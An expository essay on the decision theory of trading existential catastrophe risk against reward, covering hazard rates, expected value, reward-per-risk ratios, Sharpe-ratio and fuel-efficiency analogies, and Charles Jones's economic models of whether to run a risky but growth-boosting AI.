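# Trading risk against reward in decisions about the long-term future

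## What do risk and reward mean in a decision about the long-term future?

Some decisions involve weighing a chance of permanent catastrophe against a better future, or against reaching the same good future sooner. Technology is the usual example. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Aschenbrenner and Trammell, 2024) starts from the observation that technology raises consumption (what people have to use and enjoy) and can also create or reduce danger to civilisation as a whole. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead with a dangerous technology, how fast, and with what precautions is trading off the gain against the danger. Decision theorists, economists and philosophers have all studied such trade-offs, but they do not share a vocabulary, and they use "risk" in particular to mean different things.

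### Existential catastrophe

*Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) first considers defining what is at stake as human extinction, the obvious worst case, then revises this to the premature extinction of intelligent, sentient life that originated on Earth. The definition specifies premature extinction because humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will stop being able to support life. It refers to intelligent, sentient life because the biological species does not matter as such. If people evolved over long ages into a different species, or gave way to successors with the same intelligence and the same capacity for a good life, that need not be a loss from an impartial point of view.

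This still leaves out outcomes that seem about as bad. Greaves describes cases in which people survive but most of what the future could have held is lost. A nuclear war or a pandemic might reduce humanity to a small population living at subsistence, with advanced civilisation never returning. An oppressive regime might use new technology to control the whole world permanently, so that most future people live badly. Extreme climate change might permanently reduce the number of people the Earth can support, without hastening extinction. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, adds a case in which a superintelligent AI with the wrong goals takes control and builds a nearly worthless future, but conserves *Homo sapiens* much as humans have conserved giant pandas.

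Human extinction also may not be an existential catastrophe. Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025) points out that a pandemic could kill every human but spare other species, and that the Earth will stay habitable for hundreds of millions of years, long enough for one of those species to develop a civilisation.

An existential catastrophe is an event that ends humanity or permanently destroys almost all of the value its future could have had. Extinction is the most discussed kind. A disaster that kills billions does not qualify if civilisation recovers. Writers often call such a disaster a global catastrophe, though according to the review *Extinction of the human species*, the term has no single precise definition.

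The word "permanently" makes this definition hard to apply. Suppose a totalitarian regime takes over the world and looks set to last forever. If the definition depends on the value actually lost, Greaves observes, nobody living shortly afterwards can be sure that an existential catastrophe has happened, because the regime might still fall. She therefore prefers to define the term by the loss of *expected* value, judged on the evidence available at the time. The difference matters little to someone making a decision beforehand, who has only probabilities to go on. An action that makes a lasting takeover less likely reduces existential risk on either definition.

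A deeper dispute is whether early extinction would be very bad. It would be if the goodness of the world is the total welfare of everyone who ever lives. This is less clear on a person-affecting view, on which an outcome's value depends on how it affects particular people, because people who never exist cannot lose anything.

### Expected value, and why the future has to arrive

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) describes this way of weighing outcomes as the standard approach to decisions under risk. A ticket with a 50% chance of 10 and a 50% chance of nothing has an expected value of 5, even though 5 is not a possible outcome.

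The expected outcome can differ enormously from the most likely one when a disaster is rare. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* illustrates this with the chance that a particle collider might destroy the Earth. Running the collider would most likely kill nobody. But a catastrophe would have killed about six billion people at the time, so even a one in six billion chance amounts to one expected death. One safety bound that physicists had proposed allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years, which corresponds to a chance of about one in 50 million.

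If every death counts equally, the expected value rule requires choosing a 1-in-100,000 chance of fifty deaths over a 1-in-1,000 chance of one death, because the expected number of deaths is half as large. Some critics think it is reasonable to go out of one's way to avoid the larger disaster, which the rule doesn't allow. Expected value is still the natural place to start, because it makes clear exactly what an alternative would have to change.

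Applied to the long-term future, expected value takes a simple form, which Forethought derives in a few steps. Fix a scale on which extinction has value 0 and the best feasible future has value 1. ("Best feasible" means a future at the 99.99th percentile of how good one thinks the future could turn out.) Let S be the probability that no existential catastrophe happens in the period considered. Then

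expected value = S × (value if no catastrophe happens) + (1 − S) × (value if one does).

By definition a catastrophe leaves almost nothing, so the second term is close to zero. Write F for the expected value of the future if no catastrophe happens, and what remains is

expected value ≈ S × F.

*Introducing Better Futures* (MacAskill, 2025) uses S = 0.8 and F = 0.1 as an illustration, which gives an expected value of 0.08, or 8% of the value of the best feasible future. The approximation introduces little error, because Forethought counts a future as "near-0" if its value lies within 0.001 of zero, so a 20% chance of such futures changes the total by at most 0.0002.

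S and F are multiplied because a good future counts only if humanity survives to reach it. Improving that future therefore adds less expected value when survival is less likely. For example, raising F by 0.05 adds 0.04 to the expected value when S is 0.8, but only 0.01 when S is 0.2.

Forethought's S covers only the present century, while the full derivation also includes a factor for the chance of surviving later centuries. Dropping this factor doesn't change how the options rank, as long as none of them affects it. A factor of 0.5, for example, would halve every option's score equally.

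F is the average value of all futures without a catastrophe, including mediocre ones and ones that are worse than nothing. MacAskill therefore treats the risk of astronomical suffering as a problem for F rather than S. Forethought also assumes that F is positive. If F were negative, making survival more likely would make things worse.

Picturing F as an area can help. Ord (2023), in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, plots how much value humanity has at each moment against time and takes the value of the whole future to be the area under the curve. A catastrophe drops the curve to zero and keeps it there. A reward can raise the curve or make it rise earlier.

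Most of the interesting choices change both S and F. When a choice lowers S and raises F, the fall in S is the risk and the rise in F is the reward. Suppose a project would lower S from 0.80 to 0.78 and raise F from 0.10 to 0.11. *Beyond Existential Risk* gives a way to split the result into two parts. The fall in S subtracts 0.02 × 0.10 = 0.002, and the rise in F adds 0.78 × 0.01 = 0.0078. The second calculation uses the new, lower S because the gain arrives only if humanity survives the project. The net gain is 0.0058, which is the difference between 0.78 × 0.11 and 0.80 × 0.10.

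### Hazard rate and cumulative risk

Danger is usually spread out over time, in which case S depends on how intense the danger is and how long it lasts. The *hazard rate* is the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens, given that none has happened yet. *Cumulative risk* is the chance that one happens at any point during the period, so it equals 1 − S.

Take a hazard rate of 1% a century for 100 centuries. Adding up a hundred chances of 1% would give certain doom, but that is a mistake. The second century's 1% applies only to the 99% of cases in which humanity got that far, the third century's 1% to a slightly smaller share, and so on. To survive the whole period humanity has to get through each century in turn:

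S = 0.99 × 0.99 × … × 0.99 = 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37.

At a hazard rate of 1% per century, the chance of surviving 100 centuries is about 37%, so the cumulative risk is about 63%. Adding the risks for each century would give 100%. Addition is accurate enough when the total is small, as with five centuries at 1%, where the cumulative risk is 4.9% and the sum is 5%. If the hazard rate never falls, the chance of survival approaches zero over time. After a thousand centuries at 1%, it is roughly 1 in 23,000.

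A quicker way to calculate the survival chance is e^(−H), where H is the sum of the hazard over the period and e is about 2.718. In the example, H is 100 × 0.01 = 1, so the survival chance is 0.368, compared with 0.366 from the long multiplication. The results differ slightly because the formula spreads the danger continuously through each century. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, applies the same structure to an 18-month period of rapid AI development, using a monthly hazard rate. In the main scenario, the cumulative risk at full speed is 75%, which corresponds to an H of about 1.39, or an average hazard of nearly 8% a month. Gan presents these numbers as a scenario based on judgments about risk, not as estimates.

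The essay *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* argues that three mistakes inflate estimates of the value of reducing risk. The first is focusing on cumulative risk instead of risk per unit of time. In the 100-century example, if somebody removes the danger of the coming century entirely, the chance of surviving that century rises from 99% to 100%. But the chance of surviving all hundred rises only from 36.6% to 37.0%, because the other 99 centuries are as dangerous as before. Treating this as the removal of a 63% cumulative risk overstates the achievement more than a hundredfold.

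The hazard rate and the cumulative risk can move in opposite directions. Two centuries at a risk of 1% per century carry a cumulative risk of about 2%, while one century at 1.5% followed by safety carries a cumulative risk of 1.5%. Aschenbrenner and Trammell argue that faster technological development may raise the hazard rate in the short run while lowering the chance that a catastrophe ever occurs.

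### Two meanings of "risk"

So far, risk has meant the probability of a bad event, but an investor who calls one share riskier than another usually means that its possible returns are more spread out. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Harry Markowitz and James Tobin built the economic analysis of investment on this second meaning in the 1950s and measured risk by the standard deviation, roughly the typical distance of an outcome from the average.

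Two invented plans show that which plan is riskier can depend on what risk means. Plan A has a 1% chance of existential catastrophe and otherwise leads to a future worth 0.505. Plan B has no chance of catastrophe and leads, with equal probability, to a future worth 0.1 or one worth 0.9. Their expected values are nearly equal, at 0.49995 for plan A and 0.5 for plan B. Plan B is much riskier if risk means spread, since its standard deviation is 0.4 against plan A's 0.05, but plan A is riskier if risk means the probability of catastrophe.

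Spread can also shrink while the danger grows. Suppose that survival would bring a future worth 1 and catastrophe a future worth 0. If the chance of catastrophe rises from 50% to 99%, the standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, because the outcome is now almost certain to be worthless. From here on, "risk" therefore means the probability of catastrophe, which is the useful meaning for decisions of this kind. Economists use "risk aversion" to mean a dislike of spread for its own sake. That dislike is an attitude of the person choosing and has to be argued for separately.

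Risk analysts often use "risk" in yet another sense, to mean probability multiplied by severity. That would make little difference here, because every existential catastrophe destroys almost everything. Severity hardly varies, so the risks differ mainly in probability.

### Two ratios

Suppose a new technology would add 2 units of value to the future if humanity survives, but introducing it carries a 1% chance of existential catastrophe. The unit can be any measure of how good the future is, as long as it stays the same throughout.

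One way to judge the bargain is by its *reward per unit of risk*, the value gained for each unit of catastrophe probability accepted. The technology offers 2 units of value per percentage point. The other way is by the reciprocal, *risk per unit of reward*, which is the catastrophe probability accepted for each unit of value gained. Here it is half a percentage point.

Now suppose its developers have time for one improvement before they release it. They could make the technology more useful, so that it adds 4 units of value at the same 1% chance of catastrophe, or safer, so that it adds the same 2 units at a 0.5% chance. Either change doubles the reward per percentage point of risk, from 2 units to 4, and so halves the risk per unit of reward. The ratios alone give the developers no reason to prefer one change to the other. Are the two improvements equally good?

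## Is halving the risk worth as much as doubling the reward?

If the developers can use the technology as often as they like, the two improvements are worth the same. Using the safer version twice adds 4 units of value with just under a 1% chance of catastrophe, which is almost exactly what the more useful version offers in a single use. If they can use the technology only once, one of the improvements is usually better.

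*Exposure* is how much of a risky activity a decision-maker undertakes, measured in years, stages or amount of progress. The arithmetic is simplest when the decision-maker can choose any level of exposure.

### Choosing how far to go

Suppose an activity proceeds in stages. Each stage adds r units of reward and carries a hazard h. After n stages the total reward is x = rn and the total hazard is hn, so the chance of survival is e^(−hn). Since n equals x/r, the total hazard is also (h/r)·x. Write ρ (the Greek letter rho) for h/r, which is the risk per unit of reward, and let V(x) be the value of a surviving future with reward x. Then

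expected value = e^(−ρx)·V(x).

This is the earlier S × F, with e^(−ρx) as the chance of survival and V(x) as the value given survival. The risk per stage and the reward per stage now appear only through their ratio, ρ. Someone who can choose any x will choose the one that maximizes the expression, and that maximum depends only on ρ. Halving h and doubling r both halve ρ, so the two improvements are equivalent, whatever the shape of V.

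Suppose value equals reward, so V(x) = x, and each stage adds 1 unit but carries a 1% risk of losing everything accumulated so far. The gain from another stage outweighs the expected loss until the total reaches about 100 units, so the best plan runs for about 100 stages. Its expected value is 100 × e^(−1), or 36.8.

| | Stages | Reward if humanity survives | Chance of survival | Expected value |
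|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activity | 100 | 100 | 36.8% | 36.8 |
| Reward per stage doubled | 100 | 200 | 36.8% | 73.6 |
| Risk per stage halved | 200 | 200 | 36.8% | 73.6 |

In this example, halving the danger of each stage does not raise the chance of survival, because the best response is to go through twice as many stages. The whole benefit of the extra safety comes as greater reward.

The same problem appears in *Optimal Stopping and Applications*, in an exercise it attributes to Haggstrom (1966) about when a burglar should retire. His loot adds up from one burglary to the next, but each carries the same chance of getting caught. If he is caught, he loses everything and has to retire. A later chapter, *Applications. Markov Models*, shows that he should retire as soon as his loot reaches βm/(1 − β), where β is the chance of getting away with one burglary and m is the average haul.

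With a 99% chance of getting away and an average haul of 1, the burglar should retire once the loot reaches 99, close to the 100 above. Doubling the average haul moves the threshold to 198, and halving the chance of getting caught moves it to 199. The small differences again arise because the formula with e treats risk as continuous. Because the threshold is an amount of loot rather than a number of burglaries, the rule also works when hauls vary, and a burglar who gets lucky early should retire early.

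*An optimal stopping paradox* questions whether anyone could rationally carry out such a plan. In its example, a company grows by a constant amount per unit of time and has a constant chance of shutting down, and the owner must decide when to sell. According to the essay, the owner faces the same problem at every moment, so an owner who decides to wait at the start will wait forever and end up with nothing. Selling at the planned time would mean sticking to a past decision that no longer makes sense.

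But the owner has more to lose as the company grows, so the problem changes over time. In the example with 1% stages, continuing for one more stage after 50 means an expected loss of 0.5 units for a gain of 1. After 150 stages, the expected loss is 1.5 units for the same gain. The decision-maker will find that the expected loss equals the gain at about 100 stages, whether they calculate it at the start or when they get there, so stopping at that point takes no special resolve.

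### Other shapes of value

Value need not rise in proportion to reward. *Saturating value* approaches an upper limit, so each extra unit of reward adds less. Suppose the limit is 100 and V(x) = 100 × (1 − e^(−x/50)). Then the first 50 units of reward are worth 63 and the next 50 only 23. At a risk of 1% per unit, the best target is about 55 units of reward, with an expected value of 38.5. Halving the risk to 0.5% per unit raises the best target to about 80 units and the expected value to 53.5.

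Doubling the reward per stage and halving the risk per stage give the same 67% chance of surviving long enough to collect 80 units, although neither doubles the expected value any more. Collecting them takes 40 stages with twice the reward and 80 stages with half the risk. Saturating value therefore doesn't by itself make safety the better investment, because someone who needs little further reward can use a more productive technology to reach the same target with less exposure to risk.

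The equivalence also holds if the future is already valuable. Suppose it would be worth 120 without the activity, so that V(x) = 120 + x. At a risk of 1% per unit, the activity isn't worth starting, because the first stage would add 1 unit but carry an expected loss of about 1.2. At 0.5%, it is worth starting. The best plan then adds 80 units and has an expected value of 134. It makes no difference whether ρ fell because the stages became safer or more productive.

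### The Sharpe ratio

Investors rely on a similar argument when they compare funds by the Sharpe ratio, which is an investment's expected return above the risk-free interest rate, divided by the standard deviation of that excess return. "Risk" here means how much returns vary, not the chance of a catastrophe, so the parallel applies only to what happens when someone scales an activity up or down.

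*Portfolios of Two Assets* works through a case with a riskless interest rate of 6% and a risky asset that has an expected return of 10% and a standard deviation of 15%. The asset's Sharpe ratio is 4/15, or about 0.27. If an investor borrows half as much as her own money at 6% and puts everything into the risky asset, her expected return is 12% and her standard deviation is 22.5%. Her Sharpe ratio is 6/22.5, again about 0.27. The ratio stays the same because changing the size of the position changes risk and the expected return above the riskless rate in the same proportion.

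This is why the ratio can rank investments. Suppose a second asset has an expected return of 8% and a standard deviation of 5%, for a ratio of 0.4. Its expected return is lower than the first asset's 10%, but an investor who borrows twice her own money and invests the total in the second asset gets an expected return of 12% with a standard deviation of 15%, which beats the first asset at the same risk. At any level of risk, the asset with the higher ratio gives her a higher expected return. As *Morningstar's Performance Measures* notes, measures of this kind assume little about investors except that they like return and dislike risk. Comparing activities by ρ likewise requires no particular shape for V.

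The ranking depends on being able to borrow at the riskless rate. *Portfolios of Two Assets* also considers an investor who can lend at 6% but has to pay 8% to borrow. Borrowing to buy more of the invented asset doesn't raise her expected return, because the asset also returns 8%. At a standard deviation of 15% she still expects 8%, so the asset with the lower Sharpe ratio now gives her a higher expected return. *Morningstar's Risk-Adjusted Ratings* accordingly limits the ratio's use to investors who choose one fund and combine it with borrowing or lending.

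Other investors have already decided how much to put into a category of funds and only need to pick the fund. For them, Sharpe's *Mutual Fund Performance Measures, Factor Models, and Fund Style and Selection* replaces the ratio with expected return relative to a benchmark, minus a risk penalty that grows with the size of the position. If the position is small, the penalty is close to zero and the best fund is roughly the one with the highest expected return. Catastrophe risk works much the same way when exposure is fixed.

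### When exposure is fixed

The earlier activity adds 1 unit per stage at a 1% risk, with value equal to reward. If it lasts exactly 10 stages regardless of what anyone prefers, its expected value is 10 × e^(−0.1), or 9.05. Doubling the reward per stage raises this to 18.1, while halving the risk per stage raises it only to 9.51.

Ten stages with a 1% risk each carry a cumulative risk of only about 9.5%, so even removing all the risk would raise the expected value to at most 10, while doubling the reward can raise it past 10. Since the activity stops after 10 stages, nobody can use the extra safety to collect more reward by continuing.

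Halving the hazard is worth more than doubling the reward when the cumulative risk is above 75%. At 75%, halving the hazard raises the chance of survival from 25% to 50%, which is worth as much as doubling the reward. The example would reach that point after about 139 stages. Gan's main scenario for AI development over 18 months carries this much risk at full speed. Someone who accepted that figure and could not change the length of the period would have roughly equal reason to halve the hazard and to double the value of what comes afterwards.

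In these calculations, the activity produces all the value there is. A real technology also puts an existing future at risk, which matters a great deal when the step happens only once. Consider again the technology that adds 2 units at a 1% chance of catastrophe, and suppose the future without it would be worth either 100 or 1,000 units.

| Future without the technology | Original version | Reward doubled to 4 units | Risk halved to 0.5% |
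|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100.98 | 102.96 | 101.49 |
| 1,000 | 991.98 | 993.96 | 996.99 |

If the future is worth 100 units, doubling the reward gains 2.96 units over leaving the technology alone, and halving the risk gains 1.49. The safer version gains about half as much because the developers would need to use it twice to match the higher-reward version, and in this case they can't.

If the future is worth 1,000 units, a 1% risk means an expected loss of about 10 units, and all three versions are worse than not introducing the technology. Developers who are free to decline should do so. But if somebody else is going to introduce it anyway, halving the risk is now better than doubling the reward by about 3 units. Halving the risk becomes the better improvement once the existing future is worth more than 394 units. Above roughly 398 units, neither improvement makes the technology worth introducing.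 So for developers who can refuse, there is only a narrow range in which the technology is worth introducing and halving the risk is the better improvement. When nobody can refuse the danger, halving the risk is better for any future worth more than 394 units.

### When a larger prize is worth little more

Consider a gamble with a 20% chance of catastrophe and an 80% chance of a prize worth 10, in a future worth nothing without the prize. Its expected value is 0.8 × 10, or 8.0. Suppose value saturates, so a prize twice as large is worth only 10.5. Doubling the prize raises the expected value to 0.8 × 10.5, or 8.4, while halving the risk raises it to 0.9 × 10, or 9.0.

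The equivalence held earlier despite saturating value because the decision-maker could respond to a higher reward by taking less exposure. The same option would restore it here. If the developers could run half of the improved project, they would get the original prize of 10 at roughly half the original risk, and the expected value would again be about 9.0. Because they can only run the whole project, they have to take the full risk for extra reward they have little use for.

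Halving the risk is better only if saturation is also strong relative to the risk. Halving a 20% risk raises the chance of survival from 80% to 90%, a factor of 1.125, so if the original prize is worth 10, doubling it would be better if the doubled prize were worth more than 11.25. Halving a 1% risk raises the chance of survival by a factor of only about 1.005. Even if the doubled prize were worth only 5% more than the original, doubling would then give an expected value of 10.4, against 9.95 for halving the risk. How much risk is worth taking therefore depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra reward, especially extra consumption, falls off.

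### When time itself is dangerous

*Background risk* is the risk of catastrophe that is present whatever the decision-maker does about the activity. Suppose it is 0.5% a year, and the activity adds 1% a year while it continues. The decision-maker aims to collect 10 units of reward at one unit a year, after which the danger ends. Over ten years at 1.5% a year, the total hazard is 0.15 and the expected value is 10 × e^(−0.15), or 8.61.

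Doubling the speed cuts the activity to five years, so the total hazard falls to 0.075 and the expected value rises to 9.28. If the activity's own risk is halved instead, the activity still takes ten years, at a combined risk of 1% a year, for a total hazard of 0.10 and an expected value of 9.05. Doubling the speed is better because it shortens exposure to both dangers, while the safety improvement reduces only one. To match it, the safety improvement would have to cut the activity's own risk by three quarters, to 0.25% a year.

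The formula still applies if ρ includes all the risk on the way to the reward. Here ρ starts at 1.5% per unit. Doubling the speed halves it to 0.75%, but halving the activity's own risk reduces it only to 1%, because the background risk is unchanged. A measure that halved the total risk, background included, would again be worth exactly as much as doubling the speed.

The advantage of speed depends on two assumptions. One is that going faster does not make each year more dangerous. Suppose instead that each unit of progress carries a 1% risk from the activity, however quickly it comes. Five years at double speed then carry an annual risk of 2% from the activity and 0.5% from the background, for a total hazard of 0.125 and an expected value of 8.82. Speed still helps, but less than halving the activity's risk does.

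The other assumption is that the danger ends when the target is reached. If the background risk continues either way, finishing early doesn't avoid any of it. Over the same ten years, the faster activity and the slower one with half the risk each add 0.05 to a background hazard of 0.05. The expected value is 9.05 in both cases, so the two are again equivalent. Anyone who argues for speed because of background risk therefore has to explain how faster progress would end or shorten that risk.

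A running cost can favour productivity over safety for the same reason. *Applications. Markov Models* analyses an enterprise that pays a fixed cost each period and loses all its accumulated returns when it fails, but can then start again. With an average return of 1 per period, a 1% chance of failure and a cost of 0.1, the chapter's formula values the best plan at about 140. Doubling the average return raises this to about 409, while halving the chance of failure raises it to about 281. The safer enterprise takes more periods to build up its returns and pays the cost in each of them. Unlike an existential catastrophe, failure in this model is only a setback, but the effect of paying a cost each period is the same.

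### A risk budget or a goal

Reward per unit of risk and risk per unit of reward always put activities in the same order, but they can give very different impressions of how much an improvement matters. Which one to use depends on what the decision-maker holds fixed.

A regulator might accept a certain total risk and want as much reward as possible within it. The total reward is then the accepted risk multiplied by the reward per unit of risk, so that is the useful ratio for comparing options. A society might instead want a particular reward and try to get it as safely as possible. The total risk is then the desired reward multiplied by the risk per unit of reward, so that ratio is the useful one.

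The table compares three levels of safety. The budget is a total hazard of 0.10, which corresponds to a cumulative risk of about 9.5%, and the goal is 10 units of reward.

| Risk per unit of reward | Reward per percentage point of risk | Reward within the budget | Chance of surviving to reach the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.25 units | 2.5 units | 67.0% |
| 2% | 0.5 units | 5 units | 81.9% |
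| 1% | 1 unit | 10 units | 90.5% |

Cutting the risk per unit of reward from 4% to 2% doubles the reward per unit of risk, and so does cutting it from 2% to 1%. If the total risk is fixed, the cut from 2% to 1% is worth more because it adds 5 units of reward, compared with 2.5 for the cut from 4% to 2%. If the total reward is fixed, the cut from 4% to 2% is worth more because it raises the chance of survival by about 15 percentage points, compared with about 9 for the cut from 2% to 1%.

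### Miles per gallon

Drivers face the same choice between two ratios. Miles per gallon measures reward per unit of cost, and gallons per mile measures cost per unit of reward. Macmillan Learning's *Framing Fuel Efficiency* explains that a driver can use miles per gallon to work out whether she will get home before she has to refuel. In that case, the amount of fuel is fixed. Someone buying a car usually has a certain distance to drive and wants to know how much fuel it will take, so gallons per mile is more useful.

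In 2008 Richard Larrick and Jack Soll of Duke University published three experiments on whether people make this distinction. In one, they asked 77 college students to rank five car replacements by how much fuel each would save over 10,000 miles of driving a year. The students tended to rank replacing a 34 mile-per-gallon car with a 50 mile-per-gallon one first, although that saves 94 gallons a year and going from 18 to 28 saves 198. Sixty percent of the students ranked the replacements by the increase in miles per gallon, and 1% ranked them by the fuel saved.

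In another experiment, 74 participants said what they would pay for more efficient versions of a $20,000 car that got 15 miles per gallon. Their offers rose in a straight line with miles per gallon. Compared with the expected fuel savings, they offered too little for the versions with 19 and 25 miles per gallon and too much for the one with 55.

Larrick and Soll then tested whether changing the ratio would help people choose better. They told 171 people, recruited from a national pool, about a town with 100 vehicles that got 15 miles per gallon and 100 that got 34, each driven 10,000 miles a year. The town could upgrade the inefficient vehicles to 19 miles per gallon, saving 14,035 gallons a year, or the efficient ones to 44, saving 6,684. Only 25% of those who saw miles per gallon alone chose the upgrade that saved more fuel, compared with 64% of those who also saw gallons per 100 miles.

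The participants made hypothetical choices about cars, so the experiments do not establish that people misjudge catastrophe risk in the same way. But the same arithmetic applies to catastrophe risk. Suppose one safety project would raise an activity's reward per percentage point of risk from 0.25 units to 0.5, and another would raise a different activity's from 1 unit to 1.5. The second increase is twice as large, but if each activity has to deliver 10 units of reward, the first project raises the chance of surviving its activity by about 15 percentage points and the second by only about 3.

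## How much risk is a richer or longer life worth?

An extra $10,000 a year transforms the life of someone living on $10,000 and makes little difference to a millionaire. Economists call this the diminishing marginal utility of consumption, where utility measures how good life is at a given level of consumption. How quickly utility levels off as consumption rises largely determines how much risk a society should accept to become richer.

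In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones built a simple model of this choice. An advanced AI raises consumption per person by 10% each year it runs, but each year also carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. Society decides how many years to run it. For simplicity, Jones assumes that all the growth and danger come at the very start and that, if humanity survives, people live at the new level of consumption forever.

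### The value of a year of life

Comparing growth with danger requires a common unit. Governments use the *value of a statistical life*, which comes from what people will pay to reduce small risks. If 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to lower their chance of dying this year by 1 in 10,000, together they would pay $10 million to prevent one death on average, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe two ways to find out what people will pay. Researchers can ask them, or observe what they spend on products such as smoke alarms and how much extra pay they get for dangerous work.

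American agencies value a life at around $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years left to live, that comes to $250,000 per year of life. Jones puts average consumption at about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

Running the AI for one more year adds 10% to consumption in every later year. It also creates a 1% chance of losing each of those years, and since each is worth six times its consumption, the expected loss is 6% of consumption. The gain is larger, so the AI is worth starting. In general, let g be the growth rate, h the hazard rate and v the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Society should continue as long as

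g > h × v, which is the same as g/h > v.

Population size and the discount rate (the rate at which future welfare counts for less than present welfare) multiply both the gain and the loss, so neither affects the rule.

### When to stop

Eventually society should stop, because v rises as people get richer. They have more to lose, and each extra dollar does less for them. How fast v rises depends on the utility function.

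Under logarithmic utility, every 1% rise in consumption adds the same amount of utility, however rich people already are. If today's consumption is 1, the utility of a year at consumption c is 6 + ln c, which is also the value of v. With 10% growth and a 1% hazard, g/h is 10, so society should stop when v reaches 10. At that point ln c is 4, and consumption is about 55 times today's level. Getting there takes 40 years and carries a cumulative risk of 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%.

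Using the AI raises expected utility per year from 6 to 6.7 (0.67 × 10), so society accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction for an expected improvement of only 12%.

The result also depends heavily on the hazard rate. At 2% a year, g/h is 5, which is below 6, so society should never switch the AI on. The threshold is 1.67% a year, and Jones's two hazard rates, which he calls "completely made up", fall on opposite sides of it.

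Doubling the growth rate and halving the hazard are again equally good. Under logarithmic utility, either improvement would raise the optimal cumulative risk from 33% to 50%, because society would keep going until consumption was 1.2 million times today's level. It is hard to believe that consumption on that scale would be worth a 50% risk.

### When extra consumption matters less

Economists use a parameter called relative risk aversion, written γ (gamma), to describe how fast utility levels off as consumption rises. When consumption doubles, the value of an extra dollar falls to half of what it was if γ is 1 (logarithmic utility), a quarter if γ is 2, and an eighth if γ is 3.

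When γ is above 1, utility approaches a limit as consumption grows. If γ is 2 and a year of life is worth six years of consumption today, the utility of a year is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. That utility is 6 today, and even infinite consumption would raise it only to 7. If γ is 3, the limit is 6.5.

The value of a year of life now rises much faster. When γ is 2, v equals 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is 57% above today's level. Society should therefore run the AI for 4.5 years, at a cumulative risk of about 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a risk of about 2%. In slides from a later talk, Jones (2025) gave "2% or less" for both values of γ, but his paper supports that figure only when γ is 3.

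Risk aversion affects how soon to stop but not whether to start, since the value of a year of life, v, begins at 6 years of consumption in every case. Income affects both decisions. With risk aversion, γ, at 2, a year of life is worth only 2.5 years of consumption to someone who consumes half the American average. That person would gain from starting an AI with a 2% hazard, which the average American should refuse. For this reason, Jones expects poorer people to be more willing to gamble.

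### Infinite growth

In Jones's second model, society decides once whether to adopt the AI. Adoption permanently raises growth but carries a single immediate chance of extinction. Without the AI, consumption still grows by 2% a year. Jones uses the model to calculate the break-even risk, the probability of extinction at which adopting and declining are equally good. This doesn't require an assumption about how dangerous the AI is.

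| Risk aversion (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the mortality | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the mortality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

In the infinite-consumption columns, the AI makes everyone infinitely rich on the first day. When γ is 1 or less, utility has no upper limit, so infinite wealth justifies any risk short of certain extinction. Jones finds that conclusion unappealing. When γ is 2, infinite wealth justifies a risk of only 7.1%.

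The figure is so low partly because ordinary growth would eventually bring people close to the same limit. If consumption stayed at today's level forever, moving from a utility of 6 to 7 would justify a risk of one in seven, or 14%. At 2% growth and Jones's discount rate, ordinary growth would provide half of that gain anyway, so the justified risk falls to 7%.

Utility may not have a fixed limit. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’: An Extension for EAs* reports an objection from the economist Philip Trammell that someone with unlimited wealth a thousand years ago could not have bought modern medicine or electronics. New products may therefore raise the limit, in which case these figures understate the value of growth.

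### Longer lives

An AI that speeds up research might also cure diseases. Jones supposes that such an AI would cut the yearly death rate from 1% to 0.5%, doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. The break-even risk then jumps to 29% when γ is 2 and 26.5% when γ is 3.

Most of the jump follows from simple arithmetic. Jones discounts future welfare by 1% a year, and 1% of people die each year, so a constant stream of welfare is worth 1/0.02, or 50 times its yearly amount. Halving mortality raises this to 1/0.015, or about 67. A society could give up a quarter of that and still have 50. With halved mortality but no extra growth, Jones's formula gives a break-even risk of about 26% when γ is 2 and 25% when γ is 3. So if utility saturates, nearly all the risk worth taking is for medicine rather than wealth.

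Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Jones says lower mortality and existential risk are "in the same units", since a person who dies of cancer and one who dies in an AI catastrophe both lose the rest of their lives.

This reasoning treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as being as bad as the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people think extinction is worse, and that their view would lower the acceptable level of risk. Someone who cares about future generations can agree that the two are equally bad for each person alive but point out that only extinction prevents all later lives.

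Giving the future more weight can make Jones's planner either more or less cautious. With γ at 2, lowering the discount rate reduces the break-even risk for infinite consumption from 7.1% to 3.1%. If the AI also halves mortality, lowering the discount rate raises the break-even risk from 30% to 91%. It rises because Jones holds the birth rate fixed, so lower mortality makes the population grow faster forever, and a low discount rate gives those extra people great weight. In a simpler example, he fixes the number of births and doubles each lifespan. The population then doubles, and without discounting, the break-even risk is 50%.

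All of these figures are based on the assumption that the AI causes the entire fall in mortality. If ordinary medicine would achieve the same reduction some decades later, the AI's contribution is only the lives it saves in the meantime, and the break-even risk is lower.

### Growth without AI, and a pause

In Jones's first model, all growth comes from the AI. The forum essay adds 2% annual growth without it and lets the danger accumulate over time. In the nearly logarithmic case with 10% growth and a 1% hazard, the best length of time to run the AI falls from 37 years to 15. The AI now adds only eight percentage points of growth a year, and that change alone would cut the run to about 20 years. The run shortens further because a catastrophe also destroys a future that would have kept improving without the AI. When the AI brings 30% growth, losing two points makes much less difference.

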